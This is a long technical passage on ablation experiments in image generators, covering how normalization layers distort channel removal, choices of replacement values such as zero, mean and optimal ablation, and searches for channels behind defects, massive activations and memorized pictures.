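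Instance and group normalization also spread local changes over the whole feature map. Suppose a map has 100 positions, with the value 10 at ten positions that show trees and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so instance normalization (before scale and shift) turns the tree values into (10 − 1)/3 = 3. If an experimenter zeroes five of the ten tree positions to erase some of the trees, the mean falls to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.18, so the remaining tree values rise by 45%, from 3 to about 4.36.

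Trained networks can use this. In *Spooky Action at a Distance*, Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small convolutional networks to turn a sequence of 600 random numbers into a steadily rising line. The task requires information about each number's position in the sequence. That information can come only from the padding at the two ends, and the convolutions alone could carry it just 64 positions inwards. Without normalization, the output was flat in the middle, but with instance normalization the average output rose along the whole sequence. Group normalization had the same effect, as did batch normalization with small batches during training. The researchers point out that batch normalization with stored statistics can't carry information this way, because its mean and variance no longer depend on the input.

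### Noise and demodulation in StyleGAN

StyleGAN adds noise to the signal before normalizing it. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) add random noise to the output of each convolution, with a learned strength for each channel. They then apply the nonlinearity, followed by instance normalization, whose scale and shift the network computes for each picture from its random input. In their later redesign, Karras and colleagues describe the same order for the original generator, with both the noise and the bias added before normalization.

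Zeroing a filter's weights and bias leaves only the noise, multiplied by its factor q. The nonlinearity multiplies negative values by 0.2, and instance normalization then scales the result to a standard deviation of 1, whether q was 1 or 0.01. If noise made up 1% of the channel's signal before, noise is now the whole signal, at the same strength as the old one. The mean and standard deviation after normalization are the same as before, so checking them wouldn't reveal the change.

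The experimenter can silence the channel completely by zeroing the feature map *after* the normalization. Zeroing q as well as the weights and bias isn't quite enough, because the shift, which differs from picture to picture, remains.

StyleGAN2 instead adds the bias and noise after the normalization, so a channel whose filter is zeroed still carries noise at its ordinary strength, and the bias too unless the experimenter zeroes it. All channels in a layer share one noise factor, so zeroing that factor would remove the noise from every channel. Zeroing the finished feature map is cleaner here too.

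Karras and colleagues also replaced instance normalization with *weight demodulation*, which rescales the weights instead of the feature maps. For each picture, the network computes a factor s_i for every incoming channel *i* and multiplies the weights for that channel by it. It then divides all the weights of one filter by their combined size:

w′_{i,k} = s_i · w_{i,k}

w″_{i,k} = w′_{i,k} / √(Σ_i Σ_k w′_{i,k}² + ε)

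where *k* again runs over the cells of the grid. Consider a filter with just two weights, 3 and 4, one for each of two incoming channels, with both factors at 1. Their combined size is √(9 + 16) = 5, so demodulation turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. If the experimenter zeroes the second weight *before* demodulation, the combined size is 3 and the first weight rises from 0.6 to 1.0. Zeroing the second weight after demodulation leaves the first at 0.6, and so does zeroing the second channel's feature map.

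This matters much less in a filter with 512 incoming channels of equal weight. Removing one channel before demodulation raises the other weights by about 0.1%, and removing 20 raises them by 2%. But Karras and colleagues say that the factors may amplify some channels tenfold or more. A channel with a factor of 10, among 511 with a factor of 1, contributes 100 to the sum of 611 under the square root, and removing it raises all the other weights by about 9%. The layers that turn feature maps into colours have no demodulation, so zeroing a weight there doesn't change the others.

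### Attention weights and block gates

An attention layer has a normalization of its own. For each position, it computes a score s_j for every position *j* that it can take information from, and turns the scores into blending proportions that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_m exp(s_m)

Suppose there are three positions, with proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An experimenter who wants to weaken the layer halves all three, and the program then renormalizes them so that they add up to 1 again. Dividing 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 by their sum, 0.5, gives back the original proportions. Any common factor *c* cancels in the same way:

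c·p_j / Σ_m c·p_m = p_j

If the proportions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, zeroing the first and renormalizing gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so the other two double. Without renormalizing, they stay at 0.3 and 0.2, and the layer's output generally becomes smaller.

An attention layer still contributes to the output when its scores are set to zero. If an experimenter zeroes the matrices that produce the scores, and nothing else contributes to them, the scores are all equal and every position receives the plain average of all the values. In the layer that connects the picture to the prompt, each part of the picture would get the same equal blend of all the words, so the prompt could still affect the picture. To remove the layer's contribution, the experimenter has to zero the matrix that produces its final output, along with any bias there.

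Diffusion transformers have a convenient place to do this for a whole block. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the convolutional U-Net with a stack of blocks that combine attention with a small network applied at each position. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes the effect of block *k* as

h_k = h_{k−1} + g_k · D_k(h_{k−1}, t, c)

Here h_{k−1} is what enters the block, D_k is what the block computes, *t* is the denoising step, and *c* is the prompt or the class of object. The *gate* g_k has one number per channel. Setting it to zero removes the second term and leaves h_k = h_{k−1}, so the input bypasses the block. Peebles and Xie start training with all gates at zero, so every block initially passes its input on unchanged.

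A block may have more than one gate. In the equations in *Image Editing Models are Numerical Solvers* (2026), the attention part and the small network have separate gates. Zeroing only the attention gate removes what attention adds, but the small network still runs, on a different input. The same model also has blocks with a single gate. If a block contains another layer for the prompt, and that layer has no gate, the experimenter has to zero its output separately.

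The network usually computes the gate from the denoising step and the prompt or class, so an experimenter can't overwrite it once like a stored weight. In Peebles and Xie's design, an experimenter can zero the part of each block's conditioning network that produces the gates. *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a design in which one shared network produces settings for all blocks, and each block adjusts them with its own small set of numbers. Zeroing the shared network's output would affect every block, and zeroing one block's own numbers would leave its gates at the shared values. Overwriting the computed gate each time the block runs is safer.

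Later blocks can still rescale what remains because, as with group normalization, removing a large contribution amplifies whatever was normalized with it. Suppose the signal entering a block has variance 1 and the block adds an uncorrelated contribution with variance 3. The sum has variance 4, so when the next block normalizes it, the older signal falls to half its original amplitude. If the first block is bypassed, the older signal keeps its full amplitude.

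### Cutting a kernel down to its centre

To test a claim about how far a filter reaches, for instance that it produces a grid pattern by combining neighbouring positions, an experimenter might zero all but the centre of its *kernel*, the grid of weights for one incoming array. This changes two things at once.

The kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 is a simple example in one dimension. It replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours. StyleGAN uses this kind of filter, in both directions, to smooth feature maps after enlarging them. Cutting it to its centre gives (0, 2, 0)/4, which no longer takes anything from the neighbours, but also halves the response to a constant input. Two further kernels make it possible to separate these changes:

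| Kernel | Positions combined | Response to a constant 1 | Response to alternating +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1)/4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 1)/8 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0)/4 | 1 | 0.5 | alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | alternates between +1 and −1 |

The kernel (0, 1, 0) has a shorter reach than the original but the same response to a constant, so comparing the two shows the effect of the shorter reach. Comparing the original with (1, 2, 1)/8, which has the same reach, shows the effect of a weaker response. If a grid pattern appears with (0, 1, 0) but not with (1, 2, 1)/8, the likely cause is the loss of smoothing, because the original kernel removes the finest alternating pattern completely and (0, 1, 0) lets it through. In two dimensions, the centre weight of the corresponding 3×3 kernel is 4/16, so keeping only that weight reduces the response to a constant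 to a quarter.

Rescaling is less straightforward for learned filters. The weights of (−1, 2, −1), which responds to differences between neighbours, add up to zero, so the original kernel doesn't respond to a constant input. Its centre alone does, and the only factor that would fix this is zero, which removes the centre too. An alternative is to match the standard deviation of the output on the generator's own feature maps, which can require a different factor. If neighbouring inputs are unrelated random numbers of equal variance, the centre of (1, 2, 1)/4 needs a factor of about 1.22 to match the original's standard deviation, compared with 2 to match its response to a constant. Neighbouring values in real feature maps usually resemble each other, so the factor will often fall between the two. The experimenter has to decide which aspect of the response to hold constant, and report that choice.

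If instance normalization follows directly and the filter has no bias, the rescaling makes almost no difference because the normalization cancels it. A shorter kernel also doesn't guarantee that the whole network has a shorter reach. In the experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues, information travelled much further through the normalization layers than the convolutions alone allowed.

### Checks to run before looking at any picture

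Most of these mistakes are easy to find in the network's internal values, usually with a few dozen inputs, but much harder to recognize in a picture. In a diffusion model, the intact and altered networks should be compared at the first denoising step, while they still receive the same input.

1. Confirm that the network is in inference mode and that its stored statistics are the same before and after the run. Find out whether anyone has folded the batch normalization into the convolutions.

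2. Record the channel after the convolution, after the normalization and after the nonlinearity, in both the intact and the altered network. Look at the map itself as well as its mean, standard deviation and extremes. The batch-normalization example would show 0, then 4.1, then 4.1. The StyleGAN example would show an ordinary mean and standard deviation, but a map full of noise.

3. Compare the other channels in the same layer. If the removal is supposed to affect only one channel, the rest should be identical in the two networks. In the group-normalization example, their standard deviations would be twice as large as before.

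4. In the next convolution, before any further normalization, subtract the altered output from the intact output. If the removal has replaced the feature map with zeros and done nothing else, the difference should equal v ∗ a, the intact channel's own contribution, up to rounding error. In the demodulation example, with both inputs equal to 1, the intact output is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Zeroing the second weight before demodulation gives 1.0. The difference is 0.4, although the removed channel contributed 0.8.

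5. List every later layer that receives the channel, including those at the end of skip connections, and repeat the subtraction for each. For a bypassed block, subtract its input from its output instead. The result should be exactly zero at every position.

6. Put the original weights back and run the first input again. If the picture differs from the original, the experiment has changed something besides the weights, or the program is drawing fresh random numbers.

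## Choosing what to put in place of the removed part

When a channel is silenced, the later layers still receive a number at every position, and the experimenter has to choose that number. Zero is the usual choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Training fitted the later layers to the component's usual output. If a channel always stayed between 9 and 11 during training, zero is *off-distribution*, meaning the later layers never received it from that channel.

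In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of what the component's output revealed about this particular input. *Spoofing* is the damage done by the replacement value. That value can make later layers treat the input as a different one, or push them into a state that no training input produced. The removal effect includes both, although experimenters usually want to measure only deletion.

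Two invented channels show how much the choice of replacement can matter. The first outputs 9 or 11, equally often, and the error is the squared difference between the replacement and the channel's original value. The second outputs 10 at the 10% of positions that show trees and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer draws leaves wherever this channel exceeds 0.5.

| Replacement | Steady channel: average squared error | Tree channel: positions drawn wrongly |
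|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 10% |
| The channel's mean | 1 | 90% |
| A value from an unrelated input | 2 | 18% |
| The best possible constant | 1 | 10% |

For the steady channel, nearly all the damage from zeroing is spoofing. The tree channel normally outputs zero wherever there is no tree. Its mean is 1, a value it never outputs, and replacing its values with that mean makes the next layer draw leaves everywhere. A histogram of the component's values on a few hundred inputs will usually show which case applies.

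### Five replacement values

Let A(z) be the component's output on input z, and let G(z; a) be the picture that the network makes when *a* takes the place of A(z). The common choices for *a* are:

| Replacement | Value of *a* | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the network need this output at all? |
| Mean | E_{z′}[A(z′)] | Does the output need to vary? |
| Resample | A(z′), with z′ drawn independently of z | Does the output need to belong to this picture? |
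| Counterfactual | A(π(z)), where π(z) is z with one feature changed | Does the component carry the information about that feature? |
| Optimal | the constant that minimizes E_z[L(G(z; a), G(z))] | How well can the network do without information from this component? |

In the last row, L measures how far the altered output is from the intact one.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, splits the output into A(z) = μ + δ(z), where μ is the average and δ(z) is the variation around it. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only δ(z). In a pilot test, replacing attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) with their means barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the researchers used zero. They interpret a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on those heads when they are removed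 completely.

A mean in a generator also depends on what the experimenter averages over. Write A_j(z, p, t) for channel *j* at position *p* and denoising step *t*. The options include

μ_j = E_{z,p,t}[A_j(z, p, t)]

μ_j(t) = E_{z,p}[A_j(z, p, t)]

μ_j(p, t) = E_z[A_j(z, p, t)]

A GAN has no timestep *t*, so the only choice is whether to average over positions, which gives one number per channel, or to keep a separate mean for each position. Suppose a generator makes portraits in which the eyes are always at the same height. In an eye channel, the separate means are still high where the eyes usually are, so they preserve the eyes' usual place and remove only the differences between faces. A mean over positions removes the placement too. This mean is better for testing whether the channel helps to place the eyes, while separate means are better for testing whether the channel makes one person's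 eyes different from another's.

In a diffusion model, the mean should normally be taken separately for each step. If a channel's activation rises from 20 to 150 as the noise disappears, its average over all steps is far too high at the start and far too low at the end. The choice of prompts also matters, because a mean over church prompts keeps whatever all the churches have in common.

Resampling gives values that the component actually produces, but for another picture. A tree channel copied from an image of another church could put a tree in the middle of a door. If several channels are removed together, their values should come from the same z′ so that they are at least consistent with each other. In a diffusion model, they should also come from the same step. Results from a single draw are noisy, so the experimenter should average over several draws.

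Counterfactual replacement suits text-to-image models best. The experimenter can start two runs from the same noise, one with the prompt "a church among trees" and one with "a church", and copy the component's output from the second run into the first. Most of the picture stays consistent between the runs, at least until they drift apart. With a generator that takes no prompts, there is no obvious way to remove only the trees from the input. Li and Janson also note that the replacement still depends on the original input, so it can let through useful information that a full removal would block.

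### How much the choice changes the results

The best comparisons come from language models, where researchers look for *circuits*, subsets of a network's components or connections that can do one task on their own. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) cut down GPT-2 small until it could do little besides complete acronyms. When they replaced components' outputs with zero, they could make the model about 20% smaller before its accuracy collapsed. When they used the mean output instead, they removed 33% of the model and kept 100% accuracy, although only two attention heads remained. Every head adds its output to a shared running sum, so using the mean turns the head into a constant bias. They suggest that zeroing a head is more likely to drive later components off-distribution. However,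 they calculated the means from acronym prompts, so the constants may also have preserved something useful about the task, such as that the answer is a capital letter.

Some findings appear only with one type of replacement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found on one group of inputs seemed to work slightly better on that group. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the researchers used resampled values (p ≤ 0.028), but it wasn't significant in any model when they used the mean, and it disappeared when they used zero. They concluded that it came from the resampled values and not from real specialization. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), some circuits found with values from altered prompts scored 0.00 when the researchers used means instead, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92. The researchers suggest that results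 become more sensitive to the replacement as more of the network is removed.

Other findings hold whichever replacement is used. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a language model that learns from examples in its prompt to give sums that are one too high. When the researchers disabled certain attention heads, the model returned to ordinary addition in 100% of cases, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or values from a matching ordinary sum. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of making counterfactual inputs for a protein model and finds that the choice affects the size of the circuit more than it affects the mechanism. A claim about a generator is much safer if it holds under at least two replacements that fail in different ways, such as zero and a mean for each step.

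### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from a specific question: what is the best performance the model could have achieved without this component? They require a replacement that contains no information about the current input, and they keep the rest of the model fixed. Their answer, *optimal ablation*, is the constant

a* = argmin_a E_z[ L(G(z; a), G(z)) ]

No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the replacement is the constant *a*. Resampling draws *a* at random, so its loss is an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the minimum of g. Zero and the mean are constants, so their losses can't be lower either. All these methods delete the same information, which is everything the component revealed about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing.

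Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with older methods on GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences about two people in which one gives something to the other. If Mary and John are out shopping and Mary hands over an apple, the model correctly names John as the recipient. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By their account, spoofing therefore causes almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component. The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson regard counterfactual replacement as the best of the older methods when good input pairs exist. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

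The same pattern appeared when they replaced most of the model at once. Among circuits of 1,000 connections for the same task, the best one under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual replacement, 62% lower than under the mean and 88% lower than under resampling.

In another experiment, Li and Janson looked for the layers that recall facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They removed the subject of the sentence from the input of GPT-2 XL, a larger model, then restored the original values in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability returned. Restoring a group of five attention layers recovered at most 20.2% when they removed the subject by adding random noise, as earlier researchers had, and at most 42.6% when they used an optimized constant. Groups centred on the unimportant middle layers recovered an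 average of 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The constant therefore separated important from unimportant layers more clearly, on prompts that hadn't been used to fit it.

Fitting the constant takes a small training run. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting language models, starts the constant at the component's mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples stops improving. For a diffusion model, it would be simplest to fit one constant per denoising step and compare the network's noise estimates at that step. This avoids running the whole generation for every adjustment, but it ignores errors that build up from step to step.

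The main objection to optimal ablation is that the constant is chosen to minimize the harm, so the method can hide harm that matters. If a component gives the same output for every input, for example, the best constant is that output, and the measured loss is exactly zero even if removing the component would ruin the picture. Optimal ablation measures the value of the component's information about the input, which is only part of what a component can contribute.

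The constant with the lowest average loss can still fail badly on a few pictures. Suppose one constant gives a loss of 0.10 on every picture, while another gives 0.05 on 98% of them and 1.00 on the rest. The second has the lower average, 0.069, but ruins one picture in fifty. The fitted value may also fall outside the component's normal range. It may make later layers draw trees through a mechanism that the intact network never uses, and the low loss would then partly reflect that mechanism. This risk grows with the number of fitted constants. It is small when one number replaces each of 20 channels, but fitting a separate value at each of 256 positions in those channels means training 5,120 numbers.

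Optimal ablation is still a useful check on zeroing. If the trees disappear with zero but remain with the best constant, the network didn't need the channels' information about this picture to draw them. If they disappear with both, the evidence that these are tree channels is much stronger. An engineer who plans to switch off a channel in a working generator should use the result for zero, including the spoofing, because that damage will occur in practice. The loss used to fit the constant should compare whole pictures, with trees measured separately, because fitting the constant to preserve trees would answer a different question.

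### Weakening instead of removing

Instead of removing a component, an experimenter can turn it down. The simplest way is to multiply its output by a factor *s* between 0 and 1. More generally, the new value is a mixture of the original and any fixed replacement:

A_s(z) = s · A(z) + (1 − s) · a

For the steady channel with values 9 and 11, halving towards zero gives 4.5 and 5.5, both far outside its usual range. Halving towards the mean gives 9.5 and 10.5, which weakens the signal but keeps the values within that range. Where a normalization layer cancels changes of scale, the experimenter has to apply the scaling factor after that layer.

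Measuring the output property at several strengths gives a *response curve*, which can distinguish components that look the same after full removal. In this invented example, the intact generator shows trees on 20% of pixels, and people judge 1% of its pictures to be badly broken:

| Strength kept | Set A: tree pixels | Set A: broken pictures | Set B: tree pixels | Set B: broken pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
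| 100% | 20% | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| 75% | 17% | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 14% | 1% | 19% | 2% |
| 25% | 11% | 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 0% | 8% | 3% | 8% | 45% |

Deleting either set reduces trees by 12 percentage points. With set A, half of that loss appears at half strength, without any increase in broken pictures, so these channels probably do contribute to trees. With set B, most of the loss comes at the last step, along with a jump in broken pictures, so the trees may have disappeared only because the pictures as a whole broke down. The loss could also come late because other components compensate for a small weakening but not for a large one.

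In a diffusion model with 50 steps, the experimenter can also remove the component only in steps 1–10, then only in steps 11–20, and so on, always from the same starting noise. After a removal in the first 10 steps, the intact network has 40 steps to repair the picture, so the damage may not show in the final image. If the component is missing only at the end, most of the layout already exists, and the experimenter can't tell whether the component helped to create it.

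*Low-rank truncation* weakens a weight matrix in a different way. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each term measures how strongly the pattern v_i is present in the input, multiplies the result by the *singular value* σ_i, and adds that much of the pattern u_i to the output. The patterns have length 1, and those in different terms are at right angles. Truncating to rank *k* keeps the *k* terms with the largest singular values and sets the others to zero. If the singular values are 4, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 21, so keeping one term preserves 16/21 of the matrix's squared size, or 76%, and keeping two preserves 95%. For a convolutional layer with 512 filters of 4,608 weights, the experimenter can write each filter as one row of a matrix. Truncation then usually changes every filter a little, so it tests claims about patterns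 shared between filters and provides little evidence about any single filter.

A term with a small singular value can still have a large effect. If the first term has singular value 4 and the third has singular value 1, an input that contains the first pattern with strength 0.1 and the third with strength 3 gets a contribution of 0.4 from the first term and 3 from the third. The best-known example of truncation in language models is layer-selective rank reduction, which Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced in 2023. They truncated selected matrices without retraining, and severe truncation in late layers raised accuracy on some question-answering tasks. Testing several values of *k*, the number of terms kept, is more informative than testing one. A good control removes randomly chosen terms whose squared singular values have the same sum.

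### A test case: massive activations

In diffusion transformers, a few channels have values, called *massive activations*, that are far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found them at every position in the picture. In Stable Diffusion 3, which has 1,536 channels, they occur in channel 810. The value stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but rose steadily during denoising. The gate that scales each block's contribution also peaks at this channel.

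Gan and colleagues published their study in October 2025 and concluded that these channels produce local detail, such as hair and texture. In May 2026, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, concluded that they carry semantic content, including where the main subject is. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, published in July 2026 by largely the same group as the October study, again assigned them to detail. The methods differ considerably:

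| | Gan and colleagues | Turri and colleagues | *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | One or two fixed ones | The *k* with the largest absolute mean, chosen for each picture and layer | Those far above the median size, then fixed |
| Place | Output of one block | Every layer | Output of one block |
| Strength | Zero | Zero, for several values of *k* | Nearly intact at early steps, nearly zero at late ones |
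| Control | Random other channels | The *k* with the smallest absolute mean | Random other channels |

Gan and colleagues compared each altered picture with the original from the intact model. On two measures of agreement with the prompt, the altered picture scored higher 46.2% and 51.2% of the time, about as often as the original. On two measures that the researchers used for detail, it scored higher only 2.8% and 7.8% of the time. Zeroing random channels had almost no visible effect. It is unclear which channel they zeroed in Stable Diffusion 3, because the number is 293 in the appendix that describes the test and 810 in the rest of the paper.

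These percentages measure how consistently one picture beats the other, but not by how much. If every altered picture scored very slightly lower, the altered pictures would win 0% of the time. The two "detail" scores are general ratings of human preference and beauty, so odd colours or a distorted face could also lower them.

Turri and colleagues tested five models on 5,000 pictures each and expressed every score as a percentage of the intact model's. Zeroing the largest channels sharply reduced both picture quality and agreement with the prompt, while zeroing the same number of the smallest had a limited effect. Four of the models process the picture and the prompt in separate streams, and the fifth has a single stream. Disrupting either of the separate streams reduced agreement with the prompt by a similar amount, but disrupting the picture stream caused more unnatural artifacts.

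They also tried a counterfactual replacement. They generated two pictures from the same noise with different prompts, then copied the largest channels from one run into the other, within the region of the main subject. The result combined content from both prompts. This is better evidence than zeroing that the channels carry semantic content, because a network that was merely broken wouldn't produce the other prompt's subject. But for most models they copied 1,024 channels, which is a third of the 3,072 in FLUX.1 and far more than "a few". In Qwen-Image, a score for preserving content from both pictures was 18.0 with the largest channels and 4.5 with the smallest, so the choice of channels mattered greatly. In FLUX.2-klein, the scores were 19.1 and 19.2, so the test gives no sign that the massive channels are special in that model.

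*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* repeats October's winning percentages, so it isn't an independent confirmation of them. What it adds is a gradual weakening. The massive channels are multiplied by

ρ_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−12(t − 0.5)))

where *t* runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture. The factor is 0.998 at the start, 0.5 halfway and 0.002 at the end. The researchers use the weakened network as a bad example: at each step, they push the normal network's estimate away from the weakened one's. On Stable Diffusion 3, this raised a human-preference score from 21.84 to 28.65. With a fixed factor instead of the schedule it reached 27.16, and with random channels only 23.42.

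The researchers keep the channels almost intact at first "for global structure formation", which fits poorly with the view that the channels matter only for detail, as does another result in the paper. If the weakened network lacked only detail, pushing away from it should have improved mainly detail. But on the first FLUX model, without the usual method of strengthening the prompt's effect, pushing away raised a score for agreement with the prompt from 57.60 to 80.55. With that method on, the score fell slightly, from 87.76 to 86.23. The weakened network may therefore have lost some content too.

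Differences between the models probably don't explain much of the disagreement. Both groups used FLUX.1, and the May and July studies both included versions of SANA. The May study didn't include Stable Diffusion 3, which produced October's example pictures, so the choice of models may still explain some of it. The measures explain part of it, since a winning percentage can hide a large average loss or make a tiny one look large. But both groups used scores based on CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, and one group found almost no change where the other found a sharp drop.

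The difference in results most likely comes from the intervention. After Gan and colleagues zero a channel at one block, later blocks can add to it again, and their gates are especially large in that channel. Turri and colleagues zero many channels at every layer, so the network can't restore them. The milder disruption could plausibly spoil only textures, while the more severe one also destroys the subject.

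Both groups also used zero as the replacement value, which is the least suitable choice here. A channel that stays near 150 is a larger version of the steady channel from the beginning of this section. Suppose it is 148 over the background and 152 over the main subject. Zeroing it deletes this small difference, which could carry content, but also removes the constant 150 on which later layers may depend. It also changes the next normalization. If the other 1,535 channels had a standard deviation of 1, they would come out about four times as strong. Neither group's control covers these effects, because zeroing random channels of ordinary size does nothing comparable.

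A better test would use FLUX.1 with the same seeds and prompts throughout. It would replace the values of the same channels, at one block and at all blocks, once with zero and once with their mean for each step, and measure the average change in both detail and content. If the pictures stay intact with the mean, the network depends on the large constant and only a little on the channels' variation around it. If the subject changes or disappears with the mean, the variation carries content, as Turri and colleagues believe. If only the textures degrade, even with the mean at every block, the result would support Gan and colleagues.

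## Searching for the components that matter

An experimenter often suspects that some channels in a layer matter but doesn't know which, and has to find them before removing them. Testing every set of 20 channels in a layer of 512 is infeasible because there are 512! / (20! · 492!) sets, or about 4.3 × 10^35. A computer that tested a million sets every second would need about a trillion times the age of the universe.

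Testing the 512 channels one at a time takes 512 removals, and testing every pair takes 130,816. A greedy search removes the channel with the largest effect, then the channel with the largest effect once that one is gone, and so on. It selects 20 channels after 10,050 tests. But if two channels can each produce a window alone, the search may never find the pair, because removing either one has little effect while the other remains.

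Practical searches therefore test only a few sets of components, chosen by a measure that takes less computation than testing every set. *GAN Dissection* optimizes a continuous setting for each component. Other methods use the effect of removing each component on its own, the components' activity, or a gradient.

### One block at a time

Diffusion transformers have few enough blocks to test each one. Stable Flow, an image-editing method that Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues published in 2025, looks for "vital layers", whose removal during generation changes the picture substantially. In *Calibri*, Tokhchukov, Mirzoeva and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on the 57 blocks of FLUX, but measured quality instead of change. They had a language model write 64 prompts and generated pictures for each with five random seeds. Then they bypassed one block at a time by setting all its gates to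 zero. They scored the results with ImageReward, a network that predicts which pictures people will prefer. This search requires 57 × 64 × 5 = 18,240 altered pictures. Testing all 1,596 pairs of blocks the same way would take more than half a million.

Removing some of the blocks raised the average score, which makes it unclear what an "important" block is. At least two measures are in use:

change = E_z[ d(G′(z), G(z)) ]

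effect on quality = E_z[ r(G′(z)) − r(G(z)) ]

Here d is some distance between two pictures and r is the reward model's score. The change can't be negative, but the effect on quality can have either sign. For example, one block might determine whether a dog faces left or right. Removing it might drastically change half of the dog pictures but have no effect on average quality, so whether the block counts as important would depend on the measure. *FreeFlux* (2025) instead sorts blocks by whether they depend mainly on position or on content.

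Removing a block can raise the score even if training made no mistake. Training fits the network to its training pictures, while the reward model predicts people's taste, and a removal could raise the score just by increasing the contrast. The block may also be needed for something that the 64 prompts don't test, such as legible lettering. The result shows only that this block lowers this score on these prompts while the other 56 are in place. A ranking by importance needs the same qualifications, and it also needs to state whether it uses the sign of the effect or only its size.

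### Looking for telling activity

Running the intact network and recording what its components do takes much less compute than zeroing them one at a time. One pass gives the activity of every channel, so the compute needed hardly depends on the number of channels. This search relies on the assumption that a component that is active when the property appears helps to produce it.

*GAN Dissection* ranked channels for its automatic repair by the FID of the pictures that activated them most. This can pick out harmless channels. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* reports that a channel in a church generator had the fifth-highest FID out of 512, even though its top pictures looked natural. The paper instead labelled 2,000 generated pictures as normal or defective, trained a classifier on the labels, and marked the regions that most influenced the classifier's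 decisions. It then ranked channels by how well their strongest activity overlapped with those regions, averaged over the defective pictures.

This ranking missed some defects. In one church picture with a distorted texture, zeroing the top 20 channels left the distortion in place, and so did zeroing the top 20 by FID. The researchers then looked at the pictures typical of each channel and hand-picked 15 channels that seemed to share the texture error. Zeroing those 15 removed the distortion.

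The averaging is a likely reason for the miss. Suppose a channel overlaps well with one rare defect, scoring 0.5 in 2% of the defective pictures and 0 in the rest. Its average score is 0.01, so it ranks far below a channel that scores 0.05 on every defect. Zeroing more channels is a poor remedy, because in another church picture a larger set shrank a stain but also damaged the trees and the building. Sorting the defects into kinds and searching for the channels behind each kind separately would be better. The hand-picked set is a single example, so it shows that the top 20 can miss the relevant channels but not how often they do.

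The classifier can also mislead the search. The correction removed glasses and sunglasses from some faces, and the researchers suspect that the classifier had learned something undesirable.

In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) searched without labels. They call the value of one channel at one position a neuron. They estimated each neuron's activation rate as the share of 30,000 random inputs on which its value was positive. When generating a picture, they zeroed every active neuron whose rate was 30% or less. Doing this in three early layers of StyleGAN2 lowered the FID of 1,300 defective face pictures from 48.9 to 29.6.

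As a control, they zeroed a random 30% of the active neurons. In the same three layers, this raised the FID to 178.0. But in the earliest layer alone, random removal lowered it to 43.5, slightly better than the 44.9 from removing the rarely active neurons, so an improvement in that layer is no evidence that the rare neurons in particular do harm. The contrast across three layers is much stronger, but the two methods don't remove matching numbers of neurons. The number of rare neurons varies from picture to picture, while the control always removes 30% of the active ones. A fairer control would remove as many active neurons from each picture as the rarity rule does.

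Rare activity also doesn't always mean a fault. From 50,000 faces, Choi and colleagues compared the 2,000 with the highest number of rare neurons to the 2,000 with the lowest. In the first group, 76% closely resembled real photographs, compared with 91% in the second. But the first group covered 48% of the variety in the real photographs, and the second covered 22%. The researchers' labels also counted odd objects resembling hats, hands or microphones as defects, so part of the improvement may come from making unusual pictures more ordinary.

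### Finding the neurons behind a memorized picture

Memorization gives a search a sharper target. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training pictures almost exactly whenever it receives their captions, whatever the starting noise. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons responsible, one caption at a time:

1. They run only the first denoising step, from ten different noise patterns, and measure how similar the network's changes to the noise are. On memorized captions, they are unusually similar.
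2. They zero every neuron whose activity on this caption lies more than five standard deviations from its average on ordinary captions. If the similarity stays too high, they lower that threshold by 0.25, add the most active neurons in each layer, and try again.
3. They switch the candidates back on, first a layer at a time and then singly, and discard any whose return doesn't push the similarity above the limit again.

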